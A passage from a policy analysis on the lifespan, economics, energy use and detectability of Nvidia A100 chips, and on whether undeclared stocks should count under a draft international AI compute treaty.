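Combining working parts from different modules is harder in practice. The A100's memory shares a package with its processor, so a workshop would struggle to replace one bad memory stack. Swapping whole modules between servers is much easier, and taking working modules from a few servers can keep most of the others full.

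Anyone able to buy 10,000 A100s could afford to repair the ones that break. If 9% broke in the first year, having the larger Chinese company repair all 900 would cost between $1.3 million and $2.5 million and take up less than two months of its capacity.

### The limits of storage and repair

Neither storage nor repair can keep a stock of chips going forever. IEC notes that some systems have to last 40 years or more, long after their original suppliers will have stopped selling some of the necessary parts. Dead A100s can supply spares for a while, but if the same component fails in all of them, few working copies of it will be left to salvage.

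Vendor support runs out too. A three-year warranty on an A100 bought in 2021 ended in 2024. A spokesperson for Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted products without its approved hardware, software and support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Nvidia has an interest in saying so, and the repairers' customers evidently disagree. Still, every fault takes longer and costs more to fix without vendor support.

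Storing chips also means giving up the work they could have done. An owner who keeps 10,000 A100s in a warehouse for five years loses 50,000 chip-years of computing to save perhaps a few thousand chips from failure. That would make very little sense for a cloud company, but it could suit someone who wants the chips for a single large project later, or as insurance against a treaty. Stored chips pose no immediate danger, but their owner can still put them to use later.

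### Broken chips under the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, broken and surplus chips count as working until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without supervision and need permission to salvage or sell components from them. If owners obeyed the salvage rule, it would also cut off one source of spare parts for undeclared chips.

If chips reported as broken were automatically removed from the count, an owner could report 1,000 working A100s as broken and keep them, or sell chips that really had failed to a workshop that would repair them.

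Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them for use in an unmonitored facility. The price would have to exceed what a repairer would pay, which depends on the value of a working chip, the cost of the repair and the chance that it works. They also want authorities to monitor the repair sector, smuggling networks and informal resale.

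They rate payments to owners as very useful for domestic authorities looking for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, but less useful for clusters of 1,000. The undeclared A100s add up to more than 3,000. A government that is hiding chips has no reason to sell them, so a buyback would mostly reach small owners and dealers who want to get rid of failed hardware.

The draft's rule on broken chips is hard to reconcile with the idea that untraced chips can be ignored because they will fail. A state that declares an A100 and shows inspectors that it no longer works still has to count it, so it would be odd to assume that an A100 nobody has seen since 2021 has failed and leave it out of the count.

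A defender of a cutoff date could answer that the rule exists to stop false claims, while an estimate of hidden stocks should use the most likely failure rate. That distinction is fair. Deducting 4% a year would fit the evidence from running clusters, but it is probably too much for chips that have spent most of their time in a dry warehouse.

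## What do depreciation schedules and rental prices say about useful life?

If many A100s from 2021 are about to leave service, the reason is more likely to be money than hardware failure. The evidence comes from company accounts, where owners state how many years they expect to use their chips, and from the rents customers pay.

### How a depreciation schedule works

A company that buys a chip does not report the whole price as a cost in the first year. It spreads the price over the chip's useful life. Under the usual straight-line method, every year bears the same amount:

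annual depreciation = (purchase price − expected resale value) / useful life in years

Here is the result for a $30,000 chip with no resale value.

| Useful life | Annual depreciation | Value in the accounts after 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 5 years | $6,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| 6 years | $5,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 |

All three schedules charge $30,000 in total. Lengthening the schedule from three years to six raises reported profit by $5,000 in each of the first three years and lowers it by $5,000 in each of the next three. The company pays for the chip at the start, and the chip works the same under any of them.

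Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, an article on the accounts of the largest cloud companies, explains that useful life in this sense is the period over which a particular company expects to use an asset. It is not a property of the hardware, so two companies can buy the same chip and correctly choose different lives. If the chip costs $30,000, a company that plans to sell it after three years for $15,000 would record $5,000 a year in depreciation, the same as a company that plans to keep it for six years and then scrap it for nothing.

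A chip can also keep working after its value in the accounts reaches zero. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that Meta would probably keep using its GPUs for a while after fully depreciating them.

### Five or six years

Cloud companies used to write off servers over three or four years. Cooper reports that five or six is now normal. In their filings up to 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and the GPU rental company CoreWeave all depreciated servers over six years.

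In January 2025, Meta lengthened the assumed useful life of most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years. According to Feeley, who writes an investment newsletter, Meta's annual report shows that this change cut 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised net income by $2.59 billion.

In the same month, Amazon instead shortened the useful life of some of its servers and network equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. It also took a charge of about $920 million, mostly accelerated depreciation, on equipment it had decided to retire early. Feeley points out that two of the world's most experienced operators had looked at similar equipment and reached opposite conclusions.

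In the most prominent depreciation change of 2026, Microsoft extended the period over which it writes off its offices and data-centre buildings from 15 years to 25, according to *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет* on the Russian news site ServerNews. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) also covered the change in July. It has little to do with chips.

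### The $176 billion dispute

In November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, accused the big technology companies of stretching their depreciation schedules to inflate profits. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and called this a common fraud of the era (Ma, 2025, *What happens to old AI chips?*).

The $30,000 chip shows how such a gap could arise. If it earns money for only three years and its owner assumes six, the owner's reported costs are $5,000 a year too low for the first three years. The error reverses over the next three, when the chip earns nothing and the owner is still writing off the other half of its price. But a company that buys more chips every year has more of them in the first stage than in the second, so the total error keeps growing until the buying slows.

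Cooper doesn't think six years is unreasonable, and argues that managers have a reason to be realistic. If they choose too long a life, they will eventually have to report a loss on equipment they retire early, as Amazon did, and explain it to investors.

Straight-line depreciation can also make early profits look too good, even if a chip does last six years, because the chip earns more when it is new. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) gives the example of an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network. Zeoli assumes that customers rented it 70% of the time and that it cost $0.40 an hour to run. At the rents of the time, it earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. He expects about $12,000 a year after that. Half of the six-year total of $101,000 therefore arrived in the first two years,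 while straight-line depreciation charges $6,667 every year.

The timing matters a great deal to investors but barely affects a chip count. In Zeoli's example, the chip had repaid its price before the middle of its second year. After that, the owner's decision to keep it running depends on whether the rent exceeds the running costs, not on its value in the accounts. Even if Burry is right about every company he accused, those companies would have the same number of chips and would only report lower profits.

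### Can the market absorb old chips?

When critics question how long its chips last, Nvidia points to the secondary market. A spokesperson said owners redeploy older chips for inference (running finished models), scientific computing and other work.

*AI Chip Lifespans*, by Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, disputes this. He accepts that moving a chip from training to inference and then to bulk scientific work might justify a depreciation schedule of five or six years, even if the chip spends only one or two at the frontier. But he doubts that there are enough buyers for old chips. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-centre products a year, the market for old chips was a fraction of that size, and most businesses rent AI services instead of running their own hardware.

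A new generation of chips also arrives every 12 to 18 months, perhaps before buyers have absorbed the last one. Kshirsagar compares this to when Tesla cut the prices of its new cars and used ones lost 25% to 30% of their value a year. Anyone who buys a used H100 needs power, cooling and expertise to run it, so the likely buyers are largely the same companies as the likely sellers.

Kshirsagar tested the argument against rental prices. H100s once rented for over $8 an hour, but on 17 December 2025 they rented for $2.10 and A100s for $1.35. He concluded that rents for both had collapsed to operating costs plus a small margin.

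That last step looks wrong for the A100. Zeoli puts its running cost at about $0.40 an hour, nearly all of it for data centre space. His estimate may leave out some costs, such as staff, but the rent of $1.35 is more than three times as high. The A100 rented for 64% of the H100's price while offering about a third of its 16-bit speed, so customers were paying roughly twice as much per unit of computing for the A100. This is evidence against the idea that the H100 had made the A100 worthless.

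Kshirsagar still expects old chips to sell, but at prices too low to support the depreciation schedules. If he is right, investors will lose money and the buyers will keep using the chips.

According to Ma, the research firm Alpine Macro gave three reasons for thinking the fears were overstated. Better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. Inference often does not need the newest hardware, so customers can use a larger number of older chips instead. China's demand for AI chips is "insatiable", and a black market serves it where governments have banned the trade.

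### Rents fell for two years, then rose

Rental prices in 2026 were higher than pessimists had expected. Zeoli gives these hourly prices for an H100. Spot prices are for capacity rented on demand, which usually costs more than capacity on a one-year contract, so spot and contract prices are not directly comparable.

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | over $8 | peak rental price |
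| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | spot |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contract |
| 14 September 2026 | $2.75 | spot |

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* that by spring 2026 customers had booked all the GPU capacity due to come online until August or September. Most observers, it writes, had expected rental prices for the H100 and H200 to fall considerably as cheaper computing from Blackwell became available.

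Reports differ on one widely quoted set of rental price rises. In October 2026 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published rents since January, using data from the company Ornn. Asianet Newsable, an Indian news site, reports rises of 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200. An article on the Russian site iXBT, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 54% for the H100, 143% for the H200 and 9% for the A100.

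A likely explanation is that iXBT mistook a different a16z measure for the rise in rents since January. a16z also compared each chip's rent with what it would have been if it had declined in a straight line over six years, and found that actual rents were between 9% and 143% higher. Those are exactly the lowest and highest of iXBT's figures. The explanation fits the H100, because after ten months the line would have dropped by about 14%, and a rent that had risen 35% would be about 57% above it. It does not fit the H200, whose rent would be about 200% above the line, unless a16z started its line at a different date.

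Another price tracker, Silicon Data, showed the H100's rental price rising from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 by August, according to *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), a report from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. So the H100's rental price probably rose by between a third and a half. Both accounts of the a16z post say the A100's price rose too, though the increase may not have been 9%.

Rental prices have fallen over the long term, despite one year's increase. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020. Zeoli found A100s renting for $1.02 to $1.58 in September 2026, and estimates the average fall at 18% a year. The rate is approximate because he compares one company's launch price with a range of later market prices.

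### Why an old chip's rent can rise

A shortage of new chips can raise what an old chip earns, and so can better models. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, the podcaster Dwarkesh imagines a model as good as a human software engineer that could run on one H100-equivalent. He estimates that, at current salaries, the chip would rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the spot price in July 2026. He adds that millions of extra engineers would lower the value of each one, so the figure is an illustration, not a forecast.

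Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* describes a more ordinary version of the same effect, in which the same A100 can do more valuable work as open-weight models improve. Developers publish these trained models for anyone to run, so a customer can run one on a rented old GPU without paying the developer. Ornn estimates that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs.

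Ornn and a16z have a stake in this market. Ornn is building futures contracts on GPU rents and insurance against falling GPU values, and a16z's cryptocurrency arm announced in *Investing in Ornn* that it has invested in the company. Both benefit most directly from an active market in these products, and less clearly from high rents.

### What the operators report

Companies that run old chips mostly describe them as fully booked. According to ServerNews, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said in 2026 that AWS's capacity was effectively sold out and that it had never taken an A100 server out of service. He presumably meant that AWS had not retired any as obsolete, since a few will have broken. Google's head of AI infrastructure, Amin Vahdat, said in 2025 that its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully utilised.

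Besides the shortage, Garman cited some customers' need for numerical precision. The newest AI chips do much of their work in low-precision arithmetic, and some scientific workloads need more precision than these chips offer. Those customers cannot easily move from the A100 to Blackwell, whatever the price.

Amazon's example also shows that a depreciation schedule is a poor guide to when a chip will stop working. Amazon shortened the accounting life of some of its servers to five years, yet by 2026 its first A100s were about six years old and still in use. The A100 servers may not have been among those given the shorter life, but on either schedule the oldest were at or near zero value in Amazon's accounts.

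Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave disclosed a contract in August 2026 for A100s that runs into 2029. Its chief executive, Mike Intrator, had earlier said that when the contract for a batch of H100s expired, the chips were immediately booked again at 95% of the original price.

Tom's Hardware attributes the A100's continued use partly to the power and cooling limits of older data halls. An air-cooled server with eight A100s draws 6.5 kilowatts, and many older halls can supply and cool about 20 kilowatts per rack. Nvidia's racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs need 120 to 140 kilowatts and liquid cooling. An owner who removed the A100s could not install these racks without rebuilding the hall, so renting out the old chips is better than leaving the space empty.

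All these speakers profit if people believe chips last. Nvidia wants customers to feel safe buying more. Amazon, Google, Meta and CoreWeave want investors to accept their spending and their accounts. CoreWeave's whole business is renting out GPUs. ServerNews suggests that Garman and Vahdat may have been trying to calm investors. It also notes that AWS cut its A100 prices by a third in June 2025, which suggests weaker demand at the time.

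Some of the claims are weaker than they sound. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, replied to Burry that A100s sold six years earlier were still fully used, but the A100 had been on sale for only about five and a half years when Burry made his accusation. The nine years in the Tom's Hardware headline run from the A100's launch in 2020, but CoreWeave may have bought its chips later. The article doesn't give the price of the contract or the number of chips. CoreWeave's finance chief said that only a very limited share of its fleet was up for renewal, so the 95% price may come from a small and favourable sample.

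A signed contract is still better evidence than a statement to investors, because a customer has committed money. Lenders, who also have money at risk, are more cautious than the chip owners. Zeoli reports that they want GPU-backed loans repaid within three to five years, before the customer's contract ends.

Past retirements are less open to this kind of bias. Google Cloud closed its last P100 service in September 2026, nine years after launch by Zeoli's count. Microsoft's cloud dropped the V100 after eight years, and both companies dropped the older K80 after about seven. Zeoli says none of these chips were retired because they had stopped working, which fits the low failure rates at Delta. If the big clouds retire the A100 at the same ages, they will drop it between 2027 and 2029.

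### Signs of a turn in November 2026

Rental prices may have started to fall again in part of the market. SpaceX, which rents out computing power on a large scale, cut its price for small, short-term clusters of Blackwell GPUs from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to a SemiAnalysis note described in CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026).

The same note suggested that the AI developer Anthropic might not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, although neither Anthropic nor SpaceX had confirmed it. SpaceX was already offering the chips to others for about $5 an hour. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, a Chinese report on the note, puts this 23% below that Monday's H200 rental price.

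New Street Research, an investment research firm, thought SpaceX was bringing small customers' prices into line with what Anthropic and Google already paid, and did not see the cut as a collapse. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and so has an interest in strong demand for its chips, replied that rents were falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs and rising for large ones suited to training, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* (2026).

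CafeF also reports that new American export restrictions helped create spare capacity in some Asian markets. One country can therefore have a shortage while another has a surplus, and an average price would not show the difference.

### Scarcity, glut and the undeclared A100s

In the running example, the income from the 10,000 undeclared chips depends heavily on the rental market. At 70% utilisation and after Zeoli's running cost, an A100 that rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour earns its owner about $3,800 to $7,200 a year, so the 10,000 chips could bring in between $38 million and $72 million a year. If a glut pushed the rent down to $0.50 an hour, a made-up figure, they would earn about $6 million a year, and at $0.40 they would earn nothing.

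While chips are scarce, an owner who wants a profit will keep them running or sell them to someone who will. Hiding them in a warehouse means giving up tens of millions of dollars a year, but renting them out creates customers and payments that investigators might trace.

In a glut, the same owner would switch the chips off or sell them cheaply, but the chips could still train a model as well as before. The fall in price matters most to a buyer who doesn't have any chips yet and wants them for a forbidden training run. That buyer would pay far less for the same computing power and compete with fewer legitimate customers.

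Data on resale prices are much scarcer than data on rents, so this discount is hard to quantify. Age alone does not guarantee a discount. iXBT reports that sellers have recently been charging about $200 extra for the 32-gigabyte version of the V100, a 2017 chip, because it can still run some medium-sized language models.

A treaty might itself cause a glut of chips. Under the MIRI draft, companies that had bought chips for the largest training runs would have more than they needed, unless demand for inference used the surplus. Many A100s could then go on sale just as governments were trying to register them. The draft would keep counting declared surplus chips, but someone would have to enforce that rule against thousands of owners with unwanted stock.

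Alpine Macro points out that a Chinese black market will buy whatever chips the cloud companies no longer want, which can reassure investors. The same market makes chips harder to count, because cast-off A100s already have willing buyers who would rather leave no record of the sale.

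## When does electricity make an old chip not worth running?

Renting out an A100 was still clearly profitable in 2026, but a newer chip could do more work with the same electricity. Whether that is a reason to switch the A100 off depends on what its owner wants and is short of.

### Energy per FLOP

A chip's energy use per FLOP is its power divided by its speed. An A100 draws up to 400 watts (joules per second) and does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That is about 1.28 picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule, per FLOP.

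A server uses roughly twice as much power as its AI chips alone, because it also contains ordinary processors, network cards and fans. Nvidia (2020) gives a maximum of 6.5 kilowatts for the DGX A100, a server with eight A100s, which is about 810 watts per chip. Nvidia (2024) gives 14.3 kilowatts for the DGX B200, or about 1,790 watts per chip. For the H100, Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 chips use about 130 megawatts, or 1,300 watts each.

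| Chip | Chip alone, 16-bit (pJ per FLOP) | Chip alone, FP8 (pJ per FLOP) | With its share of the server, 16-bit (pJ per FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 2.4 | none | – |
| A100 (2020) | 1.28 | none | 2.6 |
| H100 (2022) | 0.71 | 0.35 | 1.3 |
| B200 (2024) | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| B300 (2025) | 0.56 | 0.28 | – |

In the best case, at peak speed, a B200 server does 3.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per unit of electricity as an A100 server. The ratio rises to 6.6 if the B200 can use FP8 for the job. The B300 is newer than the B200 but slightly less efficient on this measure.

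The latest trend estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the leading chips' energy efficiency at 16-bit precision had doubled every two years. Epoch AI's topic page *AI energy use* still gave an improvement of roughly 40% a year in 2026.

Nvidia's chips have improved more slowly than the rate in Epoch AI's newer estimate. From the V100 to the B200, efficiency rose 5.4-fold in seven years, or about 27% a year, which is closer to an older Epoch estimate of a doubling every three years. One reason for the gap is that the newer estimate includes chips from other companies, such as Meta's MTIA, which Epoch rates as 50% more efficient than the H100. Counting the switch from 16-bit to FP8 would raise Nvidia's rate to 40% a year, but Epoch's estimate excludes that switch.

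Kshirsagar cites a Silicon Data index as showing that Blackwell chips are about 25 times as efficient as older chips, and concludes that running H100s where power is limited will become "untenable at any rental price". According to the datasheets, the B200 is only 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 in the same number format.

The gain can be larger for inference, which also depends on memory and software. Nvidia projects that the B200 will have 15 times the H100's inference performance, but only three times its training performance. The same page cites SemiAnalysis benchmarks in which Blackwell generated text from one open-weight model at 4.5 times lower cost than the H100's generation of chips, though the two ran different software. Kshirsagar doesn't explain what his figure of 25 measures, and it is too high to use for training.

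### When the owner has power to spare

A commercial owner with spare power and space should keep a working chip as long as its electricity costs less than the electricity and purchase of a replacement, for the same work:

*p* × *E*(old) < *p* × *E*(new) + *C* / *W*

Here *p* is the price of electricity, *E* is the energy each chip uses per FLOP, *C* is the new chip's purchase price and *W* is the total FLOP it will do in its life. The old chip's purchase price does not appear, because the owner cannot get that money back by switching it off. (Any resale value would count in favour of replacement.)

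The table gives the cost of the work that one A100 does in an hour, at equal utilisation. The assumptions are that electricity costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, that a B200 costs $50,000 with its share of the server and network, and that use is constant for five years.

| Chip | Electricity | Purchase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 already owned | 6.5 cents | 0 | 6.5 cents |
| New B200 in 16-bit | 2.0 cents | 15.8 cents | 17.8 cents |
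| New B200 in FP8 | 1.0 cent | 7.9 cents | 8.9 cents |

So the A100 stays. For 16-bit work, electricity would have to cost about $0.28 per kilowatt-hour, or the B200 about $14,000, before replacement paid.

Most of the B200's cost is its purchase price, so better energy efficiency alone cannot make the A100 uneconomical to run here. Even a B200 that used no electricity would cost 15.8 cents for the same 16-bit work. New chips must also cost less to buy for the work they do. Epoch's older analysis found that machine-learning GPUs' computing power per dollar doubled every 2.1 years. If that continued, a chip released about three years after the B200 could do the same work for less than the A100's electricity bill. The 2026 shortage would delay this if it kept new chips expensive.

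The FP8 comparison is close enough for cooling to change the answer. Data centres measure their overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. Mytton's *How much energy do data centers use?* gives an industry average of 1.5 and a best case of 1.08. At a PUE of 1.5, the A100's electricity costs 9.8 cents, while the B200 does the same work for 9.4 cents.

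Rent for the building matters more than electricity. Zeoli's running cost for an A100 was about $0.40 an hour, mostly for data centre space. If a landlord charges for that space by the kilowatt, the owner effectively pays about $0.49 per kilowatt-hour, and buying B200s is cheaper than keeping the A100s, even for 16-bit work. An owner with spare space in its own building doesn't save the rent by removing the A100s.

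### When power is the scarce resource

Many owners cannot get more power soon. Tom's Hardware reports that in August 2026 CoreWeave had contracts for 4.2 gigawatts but only 1.5 gigawatts online. At a site already using all its power, the true cost of running an A100 is the income a newer chip could earn with the same electricity.

One megawatt can run about 1,230 A100s or 560 B200s, including their servers. The A100s provide about 390 H100-equivalents in 16-bit arithmetic and the B200s about 1,270. The owner should therefore compare profit per kilowatt, and keep the old chip only if

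(*R*(old) − *e*(old)) / *P*(old) > (*R*(new) − *e*(new) − *c*) / *P*(new)

where *R* is the hourly rent, *e* the hourly electricity cost, *P* the power in kilowatts and *c* the new chip's purchase price spread over its working hours.

An A100 rented at $1.30 an hour, the middle of the range Zeoli found in September 2026, earns about $1.52 per kilowatt each hour after electricity. With the same assumed purchase price and constant rental, a B200 has to rent for more than about $4.00 an hour to earn more per kilowatt. SpaceX's reduced price for small, short-term Blackwell clusters was $10 to $12. Long contracts presumably cost less, but they would have to cost less than about $4.00 an hour for the A100 to earn more per kilowatt.

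This is a much stricter test than whether a chip covers its electricity bill. An A100 can earn about 20 times what its electricity costs and still be a poor use of power at a site with none to spare. Kshirsagar is right that scarce power pushes old chips out, but he goes on to describe a chip that costs more in electricity than it earns in rent, which was far from true of the A100 in 2026. An owner with spare power would still have a reason to buy the A100s that a full site removes.

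### Why A100s remain in old halls

The calculation assumes that any available power can run any chip. But a data hall also limits how much power each rack can draw and how much heat the cooling can remove. According to Tom's Hardware, many old halls supply about 20 kilowatts per rack, while Nvidia's liquid-cooled Blackwell racks draw 120 to 140 kilowatts.

Some Blackwell servers can move into these halls, although Tom's Hardware concludes that Blackwell cannot. The DGX B200 is an air-cooled server with eight chips, and at 14.3 kilowatts it fits within a 20-kilowatt rack. Nvidia also sells the board inside it to server makers for use with either air or liquid cooling.

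The rack limit reduces the benefit of replacement. A 20-kilowatt rack can power three A100 servers, which together use 19.5 kilowatts, but only one B200 server, which leaves 5.7 kilowatts unused. The B200s then provide 2.4 times as much computing power per rack instead of 3.3 times, and the rent at which they beat the A100s rises from about $4 to $5 an hour. Replacement is still the better choice if the owner can get B200s and customers will move. Yet CoreWeave signed its A100 contract into 2029 while short of power, so something else, perhaps the customer's software or the supply of new servers, must also be keeping some A100s in use.

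Air-cooled halls may become harder to upgrade. MUFG's *Chart of the Day* (2026), a bank's note to clients, reports that Rubin, the Nvidia chip generation after Blackwell, needs 100% liquid cooling. Once Nvidia stops making air-cooled Blackwell servers, the owner of an air-cooled hall will have to rebuild it, find another supplier or keep the old chips.

### An owner who does not need a profit

Suppose a state holds the 10,000 undeclared A100s and wants to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the MIRI draft's limit. At 40% utilisation, the work takes

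10^25 / (312 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 8 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or 22 million chip-hours

The 10,000 chips would need about three months. Each chip's share of the server draws 0.81 kilowatts, so together they would use about 18 gigawatt-hours. At the assumed $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $1.4 million before cooling, or between $1.6 million and $2.2 million with it, using Mytton's range of overheads.

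B200s would use 5.5 gigawatt-hours for the same run and save about $1 million in electricity. But matching the speed of the 10,000 A100s would take nearly 1,400 B200s, which would cost $69 million at the assumed price. The state would have to repeat the run almost 70 times to save that much on electricity. It would also have to obtain the B200s without anyone noticing, whereas it already has the A100s.

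Electricity for smaller forbidden runs is a trivial expense for a government. A run at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would use about $145,000 of electricity, and one the size of DeepSeek-V3's about $430,000. Even if the state generated its own electricity at a hypothetical $0.50 per kilowatt-hour, the 10^25 run would cost $9 million, not counting cooling.

The state also gives up the income from renting out the chips, between $23 million and $35 million for 22 million A100-hours at September 2026 prices, but a government that hid the chips for this purpose has already accepted that loss. Electricity prices are therefore no reason to leave old chips out of a count if the concern is a determined state.

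### How visible is 8 megawatts?

Inefficiency helps inspectors because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that the building must remove. The 10,000 A100s fill 1,250 servers and draw up to 8.1 megawatts. With Mytton's range of overheads, the whole site would draw between 8.8 and 12.2 megawatts. Epoch AI multiplies the power of the chips alone by 2.5 to cover everything else, which gives 10 megawatts. For the same 16-bit computing power, H100 servers would draw about 4.1 megawatts and B200 servers 2.5.

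*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which it equates with 10,000 H100-equivalents. The undeclared A100s amount to only about 3,150 H100-equivalents, but their electricity use is close to the 10-megawatt threshold. Satellites photograph cooling equipment, which depends on electricity use, so the A100s are easier to detect than their computing power suggests.

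At 10 megawatts, the cooling equipment is usually an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, while the computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a small building with a row of towers stands out. At 1 megawatt, air-cooled chillers are enough, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have those. At 100 kilowatts, everything fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

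The 10-megawatt threshold rests on one piece of open research, a data centre classifier by Joshua Clymer. In testing, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. But those four drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, so the test gives little evidence about whether it would find a site of 8 or 9. Koopmanschap and Barten also report that cooling towers become economical between 5 and 10 megawatts. The owner of the A100s could probably use a larger number of ordinary chillers instead.

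Public searches have concentrated on much bigger sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has located sites that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It uses satellite images, permits and company documents. One site in its *Satellite Explorer*, a 36-megawatt data centre in North Carolina, is more than four times the size of the example. Epoch told 404 Media, in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that many sites below 100 megawatts could be missing. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but they don't publish their results.

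Infrared images could reveal heat even when the cooling equipment looks ordinary, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes them as particularly promising. The public demonstrations again cover very large sites. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a commercial image, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The best-known mine there uses 700 megawatts, over 80 times as much as the A100 servers.

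Electricity records could also help inspectors search, because a cluster in training draws power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But many other sites also draw a steady 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of at least that size worldwide, probably an undercount, as well as 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. Inspectors could use the records to narrow a list of suspicious buildings, but would still have to look inside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise expects images to be most useful in combination with inspections.

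Utility records are also of little use if the state controls the utility or generates its own power. Scher and Thiergart point out that some aircraft carriers have reactors producing up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a military could supply 8 megawatts without drawing on the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten think that active concealment could hide even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they stress how uncertain this is.

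### Trading time for secrecy

An owner can also make the stock less visible by running fewer chips at once. A training run needs roughly the same energy however long it takes, so cutting the power by a factor of eight makes the run take eight times as long. With 1 megawatt for its servers, the state would need about 75 days for a run of 10^24 FLOP and just over two years for one of 10^25 FLOP. B200s drawing the same power would finish 3.3 times as fast.

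If the owner could make the chips work together across several buildings, spreading them out would lower the power used at each site without leaving any chips idle. A container with 100 kilowatts for its servers would hold about 120 A100s, or 39 H100-equivalents. That is more than twice what the MIRI draft allows in an unmonitored cluster, and no one could distinguish the container from any other by satellite.

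None of these methods would find the chips before the state switched them on. In a warehouse, 10,000 A100s use no power and give off no heat, so inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informants or searches.

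## How fast does new production shrink the old stock's share?

A warehouse of switched-off A100s can stay hidden for years, but its share of the world's computing power falls whenever Nvidia or Google ships a new chip. How fast it falls depends on how many chips the industry sells. Epoch AI publishes the most complete public estimates of those sales.

### How Epoch AI counts chips

Chip companies rarely publish unit sales. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts from the revenue that the company reports each quarter for AI computing hardware. It splits this between chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives say about their earnings, and divides each part by an estimated price:

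chips sold = revenue × the model's share of revenue / average price

In the year to January 2025, for example, this revenue was $102.3 billion. If 80% came from the H100 and the H200, its successor with more memory, at about $28,000 each, Nvidia sold 2.9 million of them. Epoch gets a lower figure, 2.7 million for calendar 2024, because it estimates the split separately for each quarter.

Nvidia's shipment figures provide one good check on Epoch's method. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwells by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If Huang's round numbers are exact, Epoch's world total is too low by about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

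The estimates for other makers are based on weaker evidence. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements and divides it by a chip price estimated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For AMD, Epoch uses a revenue model like the one it uses for Nvidia. For Huawei, it relies on analysts' counts. It has the least confidence in its Amazon figures, which are based on one company disclosure, the size of known data centres and a few analysts' estimates.

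Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. The database leaves out smaller makers and doesn't subtract chips that have failed or been retired.

Epoch converts chips to H100-equivalents by their peak 8-bit speed, while the MIRI draft uses 16-bit speed. Both methods give the same result for the A100, because Epoch counts the chip's 8-bit integer speed, so the 10,000 undeclared A100s still count as 3,150 H100-equivalents.

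The table shows the totals of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates from the start of 2022 to September 2025, the last date for which its January 2026 data fully cover every maker. The A800, H800 and H20 are versions that Nvidia made for China under American export rules.

| Chips | Million H100-equivalents sold | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 0.32 | 2% |
| Nvidia H100, H200, H800 and H20 | 4.62 | 28% |
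| Nvidia B200 and B300 | 5.71 | 35% |
| Google TPUs | 2.80 | 17% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 1.49 | 9% |
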